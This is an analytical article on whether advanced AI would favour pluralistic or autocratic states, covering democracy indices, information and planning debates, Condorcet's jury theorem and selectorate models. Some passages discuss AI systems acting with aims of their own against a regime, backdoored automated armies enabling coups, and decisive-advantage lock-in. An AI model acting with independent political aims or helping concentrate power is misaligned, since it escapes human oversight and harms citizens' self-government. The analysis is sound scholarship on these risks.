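# How advanced AI could change the competition between pluralistic and autocratic political systems

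## The question and the two main answers

For most of recorded history, one person or a small group ruled most states. Over the last few centuries, more states came to divide power among parliaments, courts, parties and voters, and these states have often outlasted or outcompeted the others. Scholars explain much of this record by rulers' need for large numbers of people to provide soldiers, taxes, skilled work and accurate information. Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to meet much of that need. Researchers disagree about whether shared power would then keep its advantage, lose it to rule by one person or party, or cease to matter because a small group had gained control of everything.

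In a pluralistic system, several independent centres of power check one another and people can replace their rulers peacefully. Liberal democracy is the main example. In an autocratic system, one person or a small group rules without effective checks, and nobody can vote them out. Most countries fall somewhere between these two extremes.

### Measuring the scale

A standard measure is the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. It is produced by V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg that collects judgements from over 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Half of the index covers free and fair elections, along with the free speech and free parties they depend on. The other half covers whether the legislature, courts and rule of law are strong enough to restrain the government.

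V-Dem also sorts countries into four types. Closed autocracies hold no multiparty elections for the country's leader. Electoral autocracies hold them, but too unfairly for the country to count as a democracy. Electoral democracies hold fair ones, and liberal democracies also have checks on government power. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies and 7% in liberal democracies.

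The number of democracies is uncertain because 21 countries are so close to the line between electoral autocracy and electoral democracy that the true count could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The population figures also depend heavily on a few very large countries. Our World in Data, a statistics site that uses the same classification, puts the number of people with democratic rights at 3.9 billion in 2016 and 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall.

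Countries move along the scale in both directions. Brazil turned back towards democracy in 2023. In 2025, the United States was no longer classed as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for legislative checks on the president fell by a third in one year, while its scores for elections held steady. In all, Nord and colleagues found 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. A country could therefore change sides during the competition and still win it.

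### How political systems compete

A political system can beat its rivals in three ways. It can defeat them in war. It can outgrow them, and end up with more money, better technology and more countries that want to copy it. Or it can survive the kinds of crises at home that bring the others down, such as unpayable debt, a disputed succession or a ruler who will not drop a failing policy. The Soviet Union fell behind the United States economically and then broke up from within, without a war between them.

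On growth, the pluralistic side seems to have lost ground for 25 years. When Nord and colleagues weight each country's democracy score by the size of its economy, the world average has fallen by more than 36% from its peak of 0.60 in 2000. This is both because autocratic economies such as China's have grown and because large economies such as the American one have become less democratic. Only the growth of autocratic economies shows the pluralistic side losing to a competitor.

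Two decades ago, the political scientist Ian Bremmer proposed a "J-curve" to describe how well political systems survive at home. It holds that mature democracies are stable because they are open and settled autocracies because they are closed, while the countries in between are the least stable. In a column carried by the Nepali Times, Bremmer now argues that AI may make closed systems more stable than open ones, because it strengthens whoever controls the most data.

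### Three roles for AI

Much of the disagreement comes from people imagining different roles for AI in politics. Some imagine it as a ruler's tool. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) gives the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which towards its end had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to watch some 16 million people. That was roughly one watcher for every 60 inhabitants, an enormous drain on a small economy. A state could now assign an AI agent to watch each citizen at a fraction of the cost.

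AI can also represent citizens. In Page's hopeful scenario, each person has an AI agent that checks politicians' statements against the evidence and their earlier statements. Page adds that the companies behind these agents must have little power to slant what the agents report. A modest forerunner is Rosie, software from a project that Brazilian activists launched in 2016. It flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament and publishes them.

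Finally, AI could be a political agent with aims of its own. A political agent pursues aims in politics by bargaining, persuading, allying, administering or coercing, either for itself or for someone else. A surveillance system and a citizen's advocate both act for someone else. An AI system that acted for itself would be a problem for any government. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that this includes autocracies, because such systems could break the law and work against the regime, and a police state could not punish or frighten them. On this view, AI makes authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Bremmer forecasts the opposite, and the two forecasts differ mainly in whether the AI obeys.

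As of December 2026, superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) does not exist, but capable AI agents do. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026), a group that tests AI models, judged the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model on tasks with checkable results, though unlikely to automate AI research completely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents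 ace 79% of training-run checks*. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on everyday office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Much of governing looks more like that office work than like programming tasks with checkable results.

### Von Knebel: automation removes the causes of democracy

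The fullest recent case for pessimism is von Knebel's literature review, *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026). He gathered explanations of democracy's success from political science, economics and security studies, grouped them, and checked the evidence for each group. He then compared each group with forecasts of how large-scale automation would affect it. He separates the question of why elites ever gave up power from the question of why democracies lasted once they had.

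He finds three main reasons why elites gave power away. Growth brought greater equality, which made the rich less afraid of redistribution by poor voters, and capital that could move abroad limited how much governments could tax. Mass warfare required willing soldiers and taxpayers, and the vote was part of what they got in return. Industry needed educated workers, who could bargain. He thinks rulers' fear of armed citizens, a popular explanation, is unlikely to have been the driving force, since there is little correlation between gun ownership and democracy around the world.

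Democracies then lasted, in his account, because they did better at growth and innovation, at winning wars and at handling crises.

Automation threatens nearly every item on this list. Drones reduce the need for conscripts, and machines reduce the need for educated workers. If a few owners hold the computing power and the data, inequality rises and elites have more to fear from voters. Von Knebel sees no reason why free societies should be better at innovation if AI does the inventing. Automated weapons do not depend on the loyalty of troops. AI might also let a central government process the mass of information that Soviet planners could not handle, and he thinks free societies' advantage in handling information is the most likely to vanish. He concludes that dictatorships could replace democracies, gradually or suddenly, either by an economic path, because elites no longer need workers,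 or by a military one, because they no longer need soldiers.

His argument about why elites share power is stronger than his argument about why democracies win. Most of his points would only remove a democratic advantage, which would leave the two systems even. A few would put autocracies ahead, chiefly their readiness to use controversial weapons and to pool personal data without regard for privacy. He reports that studies of democracy and innovation contradict one another, so it is unclear how large an advantage democracies had to lose. His claim about information, the change he thinks most likely, has only weak support from the Soviet case and a 2018 article by the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He also notes that democracies choose their wars more carefully, but gives no reason why automation should end that.

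### Goldstein and Salib: most of the case for liberalism survives

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, August 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by a different method. Goldstein and Salib use "liberalism" to mean market economies under democratic government. They take the standard arguments for markets and for democracy one at a time, identify the conditions each argument depends on, and ask whether advanced AI, explosive industrial growth or the settlement of space would break those conditions.

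| Standard argument | Goldstein and Salib's verdict for the far future |
|---|---|
| Markets draw out and combine scattered information | Computers can do more of the combining; drawing out what people know but cannot state still takes markets |
| Markets move goods to the people who value them most | Holds, and cheaper bargaining cures some market failures |
| Markets reward innovation | Holds unless new ideas run out |
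| Voting pools the knowledge of many people | Weaker, because individual predictions become so accurate that voting adds less |
| Leaders who need many supporters provide public goods | Holds |
| Democracy makes the elite's promise to share wealth believable, which averts revolution | Uncertain; depends on whether revolt stays possible |
| Elections remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies | Stronger, because uncertainty grows and a long-lived dictator could entrench mistakes |
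| Rights and bargaining let people with different values live together | Stronger, because AIs and altered humans would widen the range of values |

A comparison with Karl Marx underlies the list. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward to a crisis. In the countries that industrialised early, voters and legislatures responded with the welfare state, and the crisis did not come. Goldstein and Salib think that present-day pessimists make the same mistake by extending a trend without considering how institutions would react to it. Goldstein and Salib also expect those institutions to change. AI voters, for instance, would be so easy to copy that they could swamp an election unless constitutions prevented it.

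The two papers answer different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. Von Knebel asks which system will survive, while Goldstein and Salib ask which institutions would produce the best results. The answers can differ because a system can serve its people best and still lose. Goldstein and Salib also start from societies that are already liberal when advanced AI arrives, so their argument has little bearing on an established autocracy that gets advanced AI first.

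The papers disagree about whether rulers will go on needing their people. Von Knebel expects the need to fade. Goldstein and Salib answer that a state which taxes privately owned AI still depends on the AI's owners, who are its citizens. They also address the worry that AI could make revolt impossible, replying that the AI agents enforcing the regime may have goals of their own and come into conflict with its leaders. That reply works only if the AI is a political agent with its own aims, whereas AI developers are trying to build obedient AI.

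### The third view: AI ends the contest

Some researchers think the question of which system wins will soon be outdated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out how AI could concentrate power within and between countries. Dictators now depend on supporters who can desert them, but they would lose that dependence if AI carried out the work of the state at their command. Democracies would also be at risk, because someone who had hidden a backdoor in an automated army could use it for a coup. At the extreme, one country, company or person would hold almost all power in the world.

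The argument also relies on the ideas of decisive advantage and lock-in. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to defeat or control all rivals. Lock-in is a condition in which nobody can change a regime or a set of values any longer, from inside or outside. Suppose an agency of a democratic government builds the first superintelligence, and its director ignores the legislature's order to hand it over. If the system can defeat the army, nobody can enforce the constitution, and the country's democratic past makes no difference. Bremmer expects something milder, in which a small club of technology magnates comes to dominate the United States, the Communist Party tightens its hold on China, and the two systems become more alike.

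Goldstein and Salib object that lock-in presupposes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. That is true, but no superintelligence has ever existed either, so the precedent is weaker evidence than it seems. Their better argument is that elections, separate powers and individual rights exist to prevent such dominance, and that people who live under them have little reason to agree to a permanent merger of power. However, someone with a decisive advantage would not need their agreement. Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, argues that plural societies have so far been more resilient, so the burden of proof is on those who say AI is different. Naam wants many competing AIs controlled by many different groups. Whether that is possible depends on how fast AI improves and how far the leader pulls ahead. Competition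 can continue if many groups own copies of the previous generation of AI and each new generation is too weak to overpower all those copies.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows from an assumption, for example that a ruler without human soldiers has no mutiny to fear, but not that the assumption will come true. Historical statistics can measure how much better pluralistic states have done, but von Knebel concedes that modern democracy is young, the cases are few and other causes are hard to rule out. A more basic problem is that all the data come from a world in which rulers needed human labour, a condition AI may change. Past rulers who partly escaped that need, such as those who lived on oil income, are a closer match, but there are fewer of them, and oil cannot give advice or suppress a riot, as AI might.

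Governments' use of AI so far provides real-world evidence, but it involves weaker systems than the ones in dispute and does not divide countries neatly into two camps. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems across regimes, found that the features that enable authoritarian rule, including merged databases, gaps in oversight and too much trust in automation, do not correspond to regime type and do not require advanced AI. Such evidence is better at showing whether a country is becoming more pluralistic or more autocratic than at showing which system will prevail.

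In experiments with AI agents, a researcher can change one rule and watch what happens, which nobody can do with a real state. But the agents in a simulated parliament have no lives or property at stake, and next year's models may behave differently. Researchers can use scenarios about communities that humans and AIs govern together to find flaws in a constitutional design before anyone relies on it, but not to estimate how likely those scenarios are.

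## Theory: can AI give a central ruler the information that markets and elections supply?

Von Knebel expects free societies to lose their advantage in handling information, while Goldstein and Salib expect them to keep the most important part of it. Their disagreement goes back to an old dispute among economists about whether a government could plan a whole economy.

### Hayek and the planning debate

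*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) traces the dispute to 1920, when the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not use factories and raw materials well, because without private owners there would be no real market prices for them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument from ownership to knowledge. A planner with complete information about resources, techniques and people's wants would face only a problem of logic. But that information is scattered among millions of people who each know a little about particular circumstances, such as a machine that stands idle half the week or a cargo ship about to leave half empty. Officials who collect statistics have to lump together things that differ in place and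 quality, which loses details that matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that decisions must be left to the "man on the spot", who knows those details.

That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply that information. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce.

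In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek added that much of this knowledge does not exist in a form that anyone could collect. People cannot list all their skills for a government agency. A large part of skill is the ability to spot an opportunity, and people can use it only once they learn from the market what others want and how urgently. He conceded that an economy would produce more if someone could gather everything that anyone knew or could find out and enter it into a computer, but he knew of no way to do so.

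On this account, prices combine knowledge that people have already stated or recorded (aggregation) and draw out knowledge that they have not stated (elicitation).

### Could close watching replace prices?

Hayek dismissed the computer, but fifty years later Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, argued that something like it was on the way. He sees democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. In the 20th century nobody could process all the data centrally fast enough, so dictatorships made worse decisions, which he gives as one reason the Soviet economy fell behind. Machine learning would reverse this disadvantage because it works better with more data. A state that put all the information about a billion people into one database would get better algorithms than one that respected privacy and held partial records on a million. Andrew Ng, who had founded AI groups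 at Google and Baidu, similarly predicted in Axios' *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage* that big data and fast computers could let central planning begin to compete with free markets again.

Harari's best example is medicine, where he argues that a government that forced everyone to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical records would gain a large lead in genetic research. He is probably right, but DNA is an unusually easy case because people can't change it to mislead the government, the way a factory manager can change a report of spare capacity.

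Goldstein and Salib argue that the obstacle to such planning is eliciting what people want. Shoppers and workers reveal this by choosing among real offers at real prices. On the stronger reading of Hayek, the information does not exist until they choose.

The best case against them comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who think AI is turning unstated knowledge into something a company can store and copy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) points out that, unlike older software, which needed explicit rules, AI learns from examples and so can pick up know-how that nobody has put into words. A model trained on transcripts of skilled workers' conversations can pass some of their technique on to beginners. Even crude software did some of this in the 1980s, when the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties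 to bake and when to hand out free samples.

Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns its *N* local branches with one whose managers own them. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's effort, α the share of that effort's value that the manager could realise without headquarters, and *K* the number of branches that headquarters can keep track of. If managers' knowledge cannot leave the branch, local ownership is better, which is Hayek's conclusion. If AI can copy it to headquarters, central ownership is better whenever

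λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 branches and α = 0.2. If headquarters can track only 20 branches, joint direction has to make managers' efforts about six times as valuable before the formula favours the centre. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, joint direction has to make those efforts just over 20% more valuable.

The economist Avi Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also flow outwards from the centre. His example is a restaurant chain, whose headquarters has skills in marketing and supply that its local owners lack. AI could give an owner those skills, and the owner would then no longer need the chain. He also doubts that a model of companies can support sweeping conclusions about command economies.

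That doubt seems justified, because companies plan inside a market. Walmart decides centrally what each shop will stock, but it learns from what people buy at a given price when they could shop elsewhere. Without prices, the same data would contain much less information. If a state gave coats away, someone who would have paid $200 and someone who would have paid $5 would both take one, and an AI watching the queue would have trouble telling them apart. The state could learn more by giving everyone a budget of points to spend on coats, meals or travel, but then the points would be money and the state would have reinvented prices, which Lange could have accepted.

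An AI can probably learn skills by watching people, and it can learn what they want if they face real trade-offs. Demand for products that don't exist yet is harder to learn. An AI could predict from past behaviour how people would respond to a new product, or run trials, and if the predictions were good enough, the market's advantage would shrink. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to do worst with rare situations and unusual tastes, though they also expect it to handle more of these over time.

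Even a planner who knew everything might do little better than a market. Under textbook conditions, a competitive market reaches a result in which nobody can do better unless someone else does worse. Goldstein and Salib argue that the most a perfect planner could do under these conditions is reach such a result more cheaply. But the textbook conditions exclude monopoly and pollution, so a planner could improve somewhat on real markets.

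These arguments count against central planning more than against autocracy. A ruler can forbid elections and still let markets set prices, as China's government does for most goods. But the ruler cannot learn from those prices whether people think the government is failing.

### The dictator's information problem

Officials and ordinary citizens who fear punishment hide bad news. The more a ruler frightens people, the less the ruler can tell whether their loyalty is real, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. This helps explain why authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, as Farrell (2023) notes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. These governments want to know what the public thinks without revealing it to the public.

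The problem can reinforce itself. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine*, a University of Chicago working paper, models how repression makes a ruler safer for the moment but gives the ruler more to lose if they ever fall from power. The ruler therefore chooses loyal advisers over competent ones, which makes bad decisions more likely.

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argued in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI would not break this loop, because the data are a product of politics. Officials falsify the numbers their careers depend on, and a model trained on those numbers reproduces the error. Democracies also have biased algorithms, but critics there can point out the bias in public.

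More data would not correct for opponents who pretend to support the government. If half the population supports the government and two in five of its opponents pretend to, a survey will find about 70% support. Asking a billion people instead of a thousand would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be 20 percentage points too high.

Farrell describes how the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of this argument on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Yang scored the posts with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content, then simulated the effect of training on different data. Adding more censored posts barely improved accuracy, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved it significantly, because they contained the kind of language that people on Weibo had learned to avoid.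 In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang argues that the more repression there is, the less information the data contain. AI may speed up this loss. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), large Chinese platforms now use it to suppress posts in advance, whereas human censors used to delete them afterwards.

The Twitter result also suggests that autocracies can work around this problem by training AI on what people say in freer countries. Yang argued in the Journal of Democracy in 2023 that this exchange favours autocracies, because democracies get data distorted by repression in return. But an autocracy that relied on data from free countries would lose its best source if those countries disappeared.

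Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that better technology will never remove the ruler's information problem, partly because even accurate systems produce many false alarms. A system with 99% accuracy that checks a million people, ten of whom are real threats, will flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. They conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible, which is too strong. A second check of the same quality, with errors unrelated to those of the first, would cut the false alarms to about 100, and AI agents could make second checks cheap. Their other points are harder to rebut. People who know what the state is watching for stop doing it, and local officials adjust the figures to suit whatever the centre has just demanded.

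AI would help a ruler most with facts that are hard to fake. Officials exaggerated harvests before and during Mao's famine, and a reliable system for reading satellite images could have exposed the exaggeration. AI might also reveal private opinion, because people tell AI assistants things they would never post. A government that read those conversations would learn a great deal until users found out.

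A ruler can also survive without good information. The Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949, despite some terrible mistakes, without free elections or a free press from which to learn what people thought. Poor information makes bad policy more likely, but whether bad policy brings down the regime depends on many other things.

### Copies of one AI as officials

Part of the ruler's difficulty lies inside the government. Officials have their own aims and know things the ruler doesn't, so it is hard to get them to do what the ruler wants. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A minister who wants a bigger budget or a general who wants a quiet life won't volunteer facts that count against them. Each layer of officials distorts information further, which is one reason very large organisations work badly.

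If the officials were copies of one AI with the same aims, they would have no reason to deceive one another. A copy in the capital could ask a copy in a distant province how many trucks it needed and get an honest answer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* applies this idea to Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. Google could run as many copies of an AI Pichai as it had chips for, and the copies could replace all 30,000 middle managers.

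Elected governments could also use such copies, but autocracies would probably gain more because they lack the newspapers, courts and opposition parties that expose dishonest officials elsewhere. In either system, the copies would still have to pass on the different things they saw, and a single plan for a whole country would take a lot of explaining. They would also have to get the truth from humans, and a farmer who lied to the tax inspector would have the same reason to lie to an AI.

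The whole argument depends on the copies having the same aims as the ruler. Human officials disobey for different reasons and at different times, but if training has given the copies some other aim, they all have it, and the ruler has no loyal faction to use against them.

Ordinary mistakes also become more dangerous. Suppose the harvest estimates for 30 provinces of equal size are each off by around 10%. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the national estimate is off by about 2%. If one model makes all the estimates and a flaw pushes them in the same direction, the national estimate is off by the full 10%. Another copy of the model, used as an auditor, will probably miss the flaw, and a trick that works on one copy should work on the rest. Harari counts the ability to update billions of AI doctors within a split second as a great strength of AI, but a faulty update would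 spread just as fast.

### Condorcet's jury

The mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed in 1785 why unrelated errors are valuable. Suppose a group of judges must choose between two options, one of which is correct, and each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. With three judges, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one judge. With 11 judges, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

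This requires strong assumptions. The question must have a right answer that does not depend on anyone's values, the judges must vote for what they really believe, and each must be right more often than not. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Most importantly, the judges' errors must be independent. Identical copies with identical evidence all give the same answer, so if one copy is right 60% of the time, the majority of a million copies is also right 60% of the time.

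Real judges fall somewhere in between. Suppose each judge sometimes copies the answer of a shared source, which is also right 60% of the time, and otherwise judges independently. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Number of judges | Fully independent | Each follows the shared source 10% of the time | Each follows it 30% of the time | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
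| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% | 68% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 91% | 62% | 60% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 60% | 60% |

A large enough group still gets almost everything right if its judges follow the shared source less than one time in six. Above that rate, adding judges eventually makes the result worse. Whenever the source is wrong, fewer than half of the judges are likely to be right, and a bigger group makes a wrong majority more likely. Judges can therefore disagree quite often and still be no more accurate as a group than the source they share.

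Goldstein and Salib expect this argument for voting to weaken because a majority adds less when each judge is already very accurate. But if each adviser is right 95% of the time, a majority vote among three independent advisers would still cut the error rate from one in 20 to about one in 140, which matters a lot for a decision such as whether to start a war.

### When both systems use the same models

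A democracy gets this benefit only if its citizens think independently, and AI may make them less independent. Voters, journalists, judges and opposition politicians might all consult the same two or three models. Each would have a good reason to, since someone who is right 60% of the time does better by adopting the answer of a model that is right 95% of the time. Yet if all 101 members of a group do so, the group is right 95% of the time, when a majority vote of their independent judgments would have been right 98% of the time. They also all make the model's mistakes, so nobody is left to notice them. Real voters never reached the full 98%, because they have always shared newspapers and prejudices.

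The habit could also reduce the knowledge that people need to judge independently. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who study their own problems also add to shared knowledge. AI agents weaken the incentive to study, so shared knowledge grows more slowly and, in the worst case, gradually disappears. The model shows only that this is possible.

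However, people who use the same model can still reach different judgements. Copies of the model agree when they have the same evidence, but citizens can give them different evidence. A nurse who asks about health policy can describe what happened on her ward last week, and a builder can describe a site that has waited two years for a permit. If millions of people do this honestly, even one model can produce many partly independent judgements. Fear would undermine this, because a nurse who expects the government to read the conversation will leave out what happened on her ward.

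An autocrat could try to get independent judgments from AI, for instance by ordering 11 models from rival teams, training them on different data and taking a vote. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't require the voters to be citizens. But the teams would have to believe that they could safely deliver a model that rated the ruler's favourite policy a failure, and the ruler would have to keep paying for that model afterwards. Private companies with competing models have less to fear where courts protect them from the government. Pluralism's advantage may therefore lie less in producing unwelcome answers than in protecting those who provide them.

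Voters in an election also need to know less than the jurors in Condorcet's theorem. Goldstein and Salib point out that voters only have to recognize when things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. People whose wages have fallen know it without consulting an AI, but it is harder to know whom to blame, and many voters may ask an AI about that.

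## Theory: whom does a ruler still need when AI does the work?

A ruler may knowingly keep a failing policy because it suits the people whose support the ruler needs. Who those people are depends partly on who does the work of the state. If AI takes over that work, the ruler may need fewer of them.

### Selectorate theory

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by the size of its selectorate (everyone with a formal part in choosing the leader) and the size of its winning coalition (the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in power). In a democracy with simple majority rule, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is just over half of it. Autocrats usually need the support of far fewer people. *Political Competition and Economic Growth*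 (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where every adult could vote but Hussein depended only on the Republican Guard and his own clan.

A leader can reward supporters with public goods that benefit everybody, such as clean water and honest courts, or with private benefits that nobody else gets, such as cash, monopolies and permission to take bribes.

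Suppose a country has 10,000 residents and a budget of 1,000. The budget buys either a public good worth 2 to every resident or private payments, split equally among the winning coalition. If the coalition has *W* members, each receives 1,000/*W*. Members prefer the private payments when 1,000/*W* is more than 2, which is true when the coalition has fewer than 500 members.

Now suppose the ruler depends on 600 army officers, tax collectors and provincial officials. Private payments would give them only 1.67 each, so the ruler pleases them more by providing the public good. Then AI takes over most of their work, and the ruler needs only 20 people, perhaps a few ministers and the engineers who control the AI systems. Private payments would now give them 50 each, so the ruler drops the public good and divides the 1,000 among them. The residents lose benefits worth 20,000 in total.

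The ruler would not have to pay out the full 1,000, because a supporter who helps a challenger into power may then be passed over for somebody else. In the model, the supporter's chance of keeping a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If any of the 10,000 residents could fill one of the 20 places, that chance is one in 500.

Suppose supporters value a payment next year at 90% of one this year. A challenger can offer them at most 50 each in the first year, and they can expect almost nothing after that. A steady 5 a year from the ruler is worth about as much, because 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50. So the ruler can keep all 20 supporters for about 100 a year and has 900 left over. If only 40 people were eligible for the 20 places, a defector would have an even chance of a place under the challenger in later years, and the ruler would have to pay each supporter about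 9 a year.

The people a ruler still needs once AI does the work may be hard to replace. If only a few dozen engineers understand the systems that a regime runs on, they can demand a lot from the ruler. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that leaders are safest with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, because each member is then easy to replace. This is one reason autocrats hold rigged elections in which everyone can vote. A ruler who relied on AI would likewise want systems that many people could run, or that needed no one to run them.

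A small coalition need not make everyone else poor. If AI made the budget a hundred times larger and the public good still cost 1,000, the ruler could provide it for 1% of the budget. But residents would depend on the ruler's generosity and could not get the public good back if the ruler withdrew it.

### Why an elected leader's coalition need not shrink

People can still vote after AI replaces their labour. If 8,000 of the 10,000 residents vote, a leader needs 4,001 of them, however many clerks and soldiers the state employs. Private payments would give each of those voters about 0.25, so the public good is still worth more to them. Goldstein and Salib use this reasoning to conclude that leaders in the far future will still have to provide public goods.

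However, the coalition can be smaller than the election law suggests. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues observed in 2001 that in many Indian constituencies a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so parties had to satisfy a few patrons instead of many voters. If millions of people asked the same AI assistant how to vote, the company that ran it could become such a patron.

Enforcing election results is a more serious problem. If a president loses and refuses to leave, guards, soldiers and officials have to stop following the president's orders. A president therefore needs a majority of voters to win an election, and enough armed and administrative help to stay in office after losing one. AI doesn't change the number of voters needed, but it could cut the number of helpers needed from 600 to 20. Elections therefore keep the ruling coalition large only if the AI systems that guard a leader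 stop obeying that leader after an election loss.

### The vote as a promise

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites accepted elections they might lose because they wanted to prevent revolution. Elites would have given up less by handing out money than by extending the vote, but the poor had no reason to believe that the money would keep coming.

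In their model, a rich elite sets the taxes and a poor majority can revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the economy, and how much it destroys varies from year to year. When the damage would be small enough to make revolt worthwhile, the elite has to offer the poor something to prevent it. The elite can raise taxes on itself and share the proceeds, but everybody knows that it will stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is a more lasting concession, because they set the taxes themselves from then on.

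To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each poor person earns 10 a year and the elite can transfer at most 5 a year to each. As before, people value next year's money at 90% of this year's, so a steady income is worth ten times its yearly amount.

- Carrying on without transfers is worth 100.
- Democracy, with transfers every year, is worth 150.
- A revolt in a favourable year would leave each poor person with 13 a year, which is worth 130.
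- Transfers only in the years when revolt threatens are worth 105 + 45*q*, where *q* is the share of years in which it does.

If revolt threatens in eight years out of ten, the temporary transfers are worth 141 to the poor, who accept them. If it threatens in only one year out of ten, the transfers are worth 109.5. The poor would revolt if offered only that, so the elite gives them the vote. If revolt never threatens, the elite gives them neither the vote nor transfers.

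A movement that can threaten the elite often wins less than one that rarely can, because a permanently well-organised movement can make the elite keep its promises without needing the vote as a guarantee. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the 19th century, responded with a welfare state. They later corrected the proposition that contains this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction, so the exact cut-off between votes and money deserves little weight.

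The history fits the general idea fairly well. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But it also reports that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalries within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped, especially in winning votes for women. Rulers' need for mass armies is another possible cause. If fear of revolt was only one of several causes, removing it would damage democracy less than the model implies.

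### What AI policing does to the threat of revolt

Suppose AI policing lowers what a revolt would bring each poor person from 13 a year to 10.5. Revolt is then worth 105, and a single year of transfers is enough to prevent it, so the elite no longer has to offer the vote. If revolt would bring less than 10 a year, the elite doesn't have to offer anything.

Policing that makes revolts rarer but no weaker has a different effect. Suppose a government uses surveillance to break up nearly every protest movement, but fails to stop one about once a decade. Protesters that year have little reason to trust a promise of money, so the government may have to give up some real power. In the model, then, better surveillance does not always help a ruler, and it helps most when it also works during a crisis.

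This is uncertain. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that if a government adjusts a system for predicting unrest to raise fewer false alarms, it will miss more real threats. They describe China as swinging between tightening and abrupt loosening for this reason. Better predictions would ease this trade-off but not remove it.

Goldstein and Salib add that new technology could put powerful weapons within reach of ordinary citizens, giving leaders more to fear. This threat seems less likely to lead to democracy than the old threat of revolt. A crowd that fills the capital can send delegates to negotiate and go home when it gets the vote, but a few people with a home-made biological weapon can't promise that nobody else will build one. A government might therefore respond with more surveillance.

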